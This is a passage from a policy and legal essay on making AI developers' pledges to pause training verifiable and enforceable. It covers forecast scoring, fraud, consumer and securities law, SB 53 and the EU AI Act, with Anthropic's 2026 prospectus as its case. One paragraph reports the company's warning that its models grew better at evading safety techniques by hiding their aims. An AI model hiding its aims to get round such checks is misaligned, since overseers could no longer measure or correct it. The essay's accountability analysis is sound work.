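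A company could give outsiders more forecasts to score by predicting smaller things more often, such as whether certain safeguards will be ready by June or whether its next model will pass a particular test. Anthropic already sets safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress on them. If it attached a probability to each goal, outsiders could learn within a year or two whether it tends to be overconfident, but they still wouldn't learn much about whether it would stop training when stopping was expensive.

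### When the forecaster controls the outcome

A company, unlike a weather forecaster, can make its own forecast come true. Once it has published a 30 percent probability of pausing, it will get a better score by carrying on than by pausing. It could get a perfect score every year by publishing zero and never pausing, whatever its models turned out to be capable of. A company that published 95 percent could improve its score by halting everything for an afternoon just before the year ended. Specifying a minimum length for the pause would rule out such a brief halt, but it would not prevent the other two strategies.

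Probably no one would keep training a dangerous model just to get a better Brier score. That incentive would matter only if a regulator fined developers for bad scores, so regulators probably shouldn't impose such fines.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score. The company's estimate of *r* can be scored only if the trigger occurs, and its estimate of *q* only if it doesn't. If the trigger has a 10 percent chance of occurring each year, outsiders will wait ten years on average for their first evidence about *r*. A company that decides for itself whether the trigger has occurred can delay the test further by not declaring that it has.

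### Proving a breach

To show that a company has broken its pledge to pause, an accuser has to establish four things.

| What the accuser must show | Who could verify it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger occurred | Outside reviewers, embedded evaluators, the company itself | Much of the evidence is secret or ambiguous |
| The policy was in force that day | Anyone with a dated copy | Very little |
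| No exit clause applied | A body with access to several companies | The clause may depend on rivals' plans |
| The company did not pause | Staff, embedded evaluators | Outsiders don't know the original schedule |

Even well-informed outsiders have difficulty telling whether the trigger has been met. AP (2026) reported on 5 November that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The company's threshold for automated research requires a doubling that is plausibly due in large part to automation, so the finding alone does not show that the threshold was met. A laboratory might double its pace without any help from AI by buying enough extra computers.

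According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors five days later, in an amendment to a share prospectus, that it had met the threshold, but added, "We continue to assess the underlying data." He found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone checking the pledge would have had to read the amendment.

The April version of Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers from being related to, romantically involved with or living with its staff. Reviewers receive a nearly complete risk report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, including on Anthropic's conduct. A reviewer could confirm that the conditions for a pause had been met a month after the company had decided to go ahead, which would be too late to prevent a breach but would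 still be evidence of one.

These reviewers mostly judge what the company has written down. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, can watch what it does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would host them even if its competitors did not. An evaluator with access to the training logs could quickly check whether a run had stopped or had only been renamed. But evaluators usually have to keep company information confidential. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from communicating some material, including forecasts for future models. An agreement with evaluators should at least let them publish a yes or no on each of the four conditions.

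The exit clause is probably the hardest condition to check. To hold Anthropic to its promise to delay when it is clearly in the lead, an accuser would have to prove what Anthropic knew about OpenAI's plans. Evaluators working only in Anthropic's offices couldn't check whether that information was accurate.

Employees can most easily tell whether work has stopped. Anthropic's policy lets them report violations anonymously, including to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. The board is told about these reports every quarter. If a report is confirmed and involves a serious safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly. It may also tell the public, but does not have to.

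### Promises nobody meant to keep

A company that breaks its pledge may have committed fraud if it never meant to keep it, but not if it sincerely meant it and later changed its mind. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an 1885 English case, directors invited the public to lend their company money to expand the business, when they actually wanted it to pay off pressing debts. The court found them liable for deceit. Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that a person's state of mind is a fact, so misrepresenting an intention is a misstatement of fact.

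*Insincere Promises* (2005), by the American law professors Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass, explains that a promise normally conveys that the speaker intends to keep it, so a speaker with no such intention misrepresents a fact. American law calls this promissory fraud, and a speaker can in principle commit it even if he keeps the promise. Ayres and Klass treat the implied message as a default that a speaker can change by disclosing his doubts. On this view, a company that pledges to pause and publishes a 40 percent chance of doing so faces little risk from a fraud claim, while one that hides a private estimate of 3 percent faces much more.

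The best evidence that a pledge was insincere would be a memo in which the directors estimated *r*, so a cautious lawyer might advise them never to write one. The directors would then know less about their own company, and a court would have to infer their intentions from a broken pledge, which is rarely strong evidence by itself.

Most members of the public couldn't bring such a case anyway. A claimant generally has to show that they relied on the promise and lost something as a result. Someone who merely felt reassured by a safety policy has not suffered the kind of loss that courts compensate. A claim for breach of contract would usually fail even earlier, because the public gave the company nothing in return for its pledge.

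### Misleading customers

Consumer law depends less on what the company intended. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If businesses chose an AI model partly because its maker had promised to pause when necessary, the FTC could argue that the promise mattered.

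The closest precedent on rewriting a promise is the FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold *Hooked on Phonics*. Gateway told customers that it would not rent out their personal information, then changed its privacy policy and rented out information collected under the old one. The FTC treated the retroactive change as an unfair practice, and Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned. A company can usually change its promises to future customers, but it can't always apply the change to people who relied on the old wording.

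A pledge to pause fits this precedent imperfectly. Gateway's broken promise concerned its customers' own names and addresses, whereas a customer who bought a month of access to an AI model has received that month even if the developer later breaks its pledge. The FTC also chooses its own cases, and consumers can't sue under the FTC Act. The agency's usual remedy is an order about future conduct, though breaking such an order can be expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated an FTC order on privacy.

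California's consumer law lets private citizens sue companies over misleading statements. Marc Kasky, an activist, used it to sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the state's supreme court held in *Kasky v. Nike* that such statements could count as commercial speech, which can be punished if it is misleading. Nike later settled for $1.5 million. Since 2004, however, private claimants have had to show that they lost money or property.

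### Misleading investors

Under a 1995 American statute, investors usually can't win damages over a company's forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what might turn out differently, or if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. This protection, known as a safe harbour, covers management's plans as well as its predictions, so it could apply to both "We will pause" and "There is a thirty percent chance that we will pause". It doesn't apply to cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's market regulator.

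Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour. Anthropic priced its offering on 18 November (Anthropic 2026), and the safe harbour does not protect the prospectus, though courts also give weight to specific warnings under an older doctrine. The underwriters had 30 days to buy additional shares. Amodei announced the delay to pretraining within that period, on 30 November, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applied to what he wrote.

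Buyers in a public offering can sue the company over a false statement of an important fact, or a misleading omission, without proving that it acted dishonestly. But a stated probability is an opinion, and the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves to be wrong. The case concerned a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. Under the ruling, a company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it states, if the opinion contains a false fact, or if leaving out facts about the opinion's basis makes the statement misleading.

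This test is sensible for forecasts of pausing. A company that published a 30 percent chance of pausing and then didn't pause would not be held to account for the forecast, but it would be if its board had privately settled on 3 percent. It might also be held to account if it published "we believe there is a thirty percent chance" without anyone having studied the question, because investors would assume that somebody had.

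Pledges have a different weakness in court, where they may be treated as aspirations rather than statements of fact. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned after breaking the company's ethics code, shareholders argued that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, partly for that reason. A promise to stop a specific activity would be harder to dismiss this way than "we would strongly consider pausing".

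Securities law also protects investors, whose interests may be the opposite of the public's. They are likely to lose money if a company pauses unexpectedly, and may make money if it quietly breaks its pledge to pause. They would have good reason to complain about the breach only if it led to an accident, a scandal or a fine that lowered the share price. Shareholder lawsuits may therefore do more to stop a company from understating its willingness to pause than from overstating it.

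### What Anthropic's prospectus says about stopping

Anthropic's prospectus has been public since 26 October 2026. Its warnings to investors are unusually long, taking up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

One of the warnings closely resembles the trigger in a pledge to pause. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause in this situation. The passage Ortutay quotes lists safety incidents, government intervention and damage to the company's reputation and business as consequences, but not a pause.

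*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they share its goals "may decline as a result". If the trigger for a pause depends on that measurement, the company may become less able to tell when it has been met.

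Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not pace its development alone, apart from hosting evaluators, and that it was downplaying its willingness to accept real costs for safety. He also thought its central business plan was to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. A month later Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run without waiting for the rest of the industry, which would have surprised an investor who had relied on his reading.

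If another company decided on such a delay before selling its shares and didn't tell the buyers, they could argue that it had left out something important. Anthropic does not appear to have faced that accusation, and it could reply that it had warned investors about its unusual priorities. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its opening pages that the company must balance investors' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects.

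Delaware law lets shareholders sue to enforce that balance if they own at least 2 percent of the company or, for a listed company, $2 million worth of shares. At the offering price, that is about 24,100 Anthropic shares. Someone who wanted a pause could buy that many and sue, arguing that the directors had neglected the mission by refusing to pause. The suit would probably fail, because the law gives directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance, but the shareholder might get to see some of the directors' documents.

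The prospectus also shows that securities law can lead a company to disclose that it has met a trigger. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. Eight days later, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold. American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to update the warning. Its own safety policy did not require it to announce the finding that quickly.

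### Laws written for frontier developers

Three newer laws deal directly with safety policies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers of very large models with revenues above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 therefore turns a published safety policy into something like a legal duty, although the company chooses most of the content.

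SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. This rule could cover both forecasts and pledges, in any document, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The company would therefore not be liable if such a forecast proved wrong, or if it later broke such a pledge, unless the pledge was part of the required framework.

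The law has already led to a dispute over what a company had promised. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. A more precise framework would have prevented the dispute, whichever side was right.

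New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union goes furthest in holding companies to conditional pledges. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from those models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories pledge to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission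 has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe.

The Code also asks for something close to *t*. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached, and it may give the estimate as a probability distribution. It has to show its framework to the EU's AI Office but can publish a much shorter summary, so the regulator may receive a forecast that nobody else can score. The company doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to pause.

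### Which document contains the pledge

A company can amend the framework that SB 53 requires. If the change is important, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The attorney general could still act on a violation of the old version, but the law doesn't stop a company from removing a pledge shortly before its trigger occurs. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Whether or not this broke its word, SB 53 would have allowed such an amendment as long as the company explained it.

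The EU leaves less room for this. A signatory to the Code can rewrite its framework, but it must send the new version to the AI Office and keep rules for deciding when a risk is unacceptable. The company writes those rules itself, so it could raise the level of risk it accepts, though the Commission might object. If it leaves the Code, the AI Act still applies.

Anthropic's current pledges to delay are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls voluntary. In a footnote to the April version, Anthropic explained that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", and it has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. California's requirement that a company comply with its published framework probably doesn't cover the pledges unless the Frontier Compliance Framework repeats them. The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy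 also counts as a framework under the law, since it sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic would reply that it had clearly identified which document was voluntary and which was for legal compliance.

Companies may have legitimate reasons to keep the documents apart. A compliance framework has to cover details that would clutter a statement of priorities, and a company may make bolder promises if breaking them doesn't lead to a fine. But the separation may leave the statements readers care about most with the least legal force. A company could fix this by adding one line to its compliance framework that incorporates the pledge.

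### Comparing the remedies

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | What it could cost the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scoring | Anyone | Inaccurate forecasts | Credibility |
| Fraud | People who relied on the statement and lost something | Insincere pledges and forecasts | Damages |
| Consumer protection | Mainly the FTC | Claims that mislead customers | An order, then fines for breaking it |
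| Securities law | Investors and the SEC | Misleading statements and omissions | Investors' losses |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Breaches of the required framework; misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Failure to manage systemic risk | Up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal of a model |

The penalties differ greatly in size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to Rijo, so it took in a million dollars roughly every eight minutes. His figures for the first nine months add up to about $33 billion, 3 percent of which is about $1 billion. A single Californian fine would hardly affect a decision about whether to pause, except through embarrassment, but a large European one might.

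Damages are of limited use if the pledge was supposed to prevent a catastrophe. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry as a whole may not be able to cover one. An order to withdraw a model could help more if it came early enough, but withdrawing a model in Europe doesn't stop the company from training the next one in the United States.

A company faces no penalty under any of the legal routes for an honest forecast that turns out to be inaccurate. This is right, because companies would otherwise stop publishing forecasts or make them meaningless. But it means that public scoring is the only check on such forecasts, and scoring requires a proper record.

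### A record that outsiders could check

To make both its pledge and its forecasts checkable, a company would need to publish:

- the exact pledge, including which activity stops, for how long, what the trigger is and when an exit clause applies;
- whether the pledge is part of a framework that the law requires;
- dated estimates of *t*, *r* and *q*, with the names or positions of the people who made them;
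- every formal finding on whether the trigger has occurred, including the negative ones;
- every use of an exit clause, with the evidence about rivals;
- the planned start of each large training run, so that outsiders can tell a delay from an ordinary gap;
- every amendment, with a statement of whether the old wording would have required a pause.

Parts of a company's schedule or forecast would help competitors, so the company could give those parts to an outside evaluator and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. When the company released the text a year later, anyone could recompute the hash and check that nobody had changed it. This wouldn't show that the schedule or forecast was honest, but it would stop the company from inventing one afterwards.

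Suppose a company records *t* as 50 percent, *r* as 50 percent and *q* as 10 percent for the next two years. It also pledges to halt pretraining for three months if the trigger occurs, unless a rival is about to overtake it. The trigger occurs in May and the company continues pretraining. Its estimates of *t* and *r* each score 0.25, and *q* gets no score. The company has kept its pledge if the evaluator confirms that a rival was about to overtake it, and has broken it if there was no such rival, but the scores are the same in both cases.
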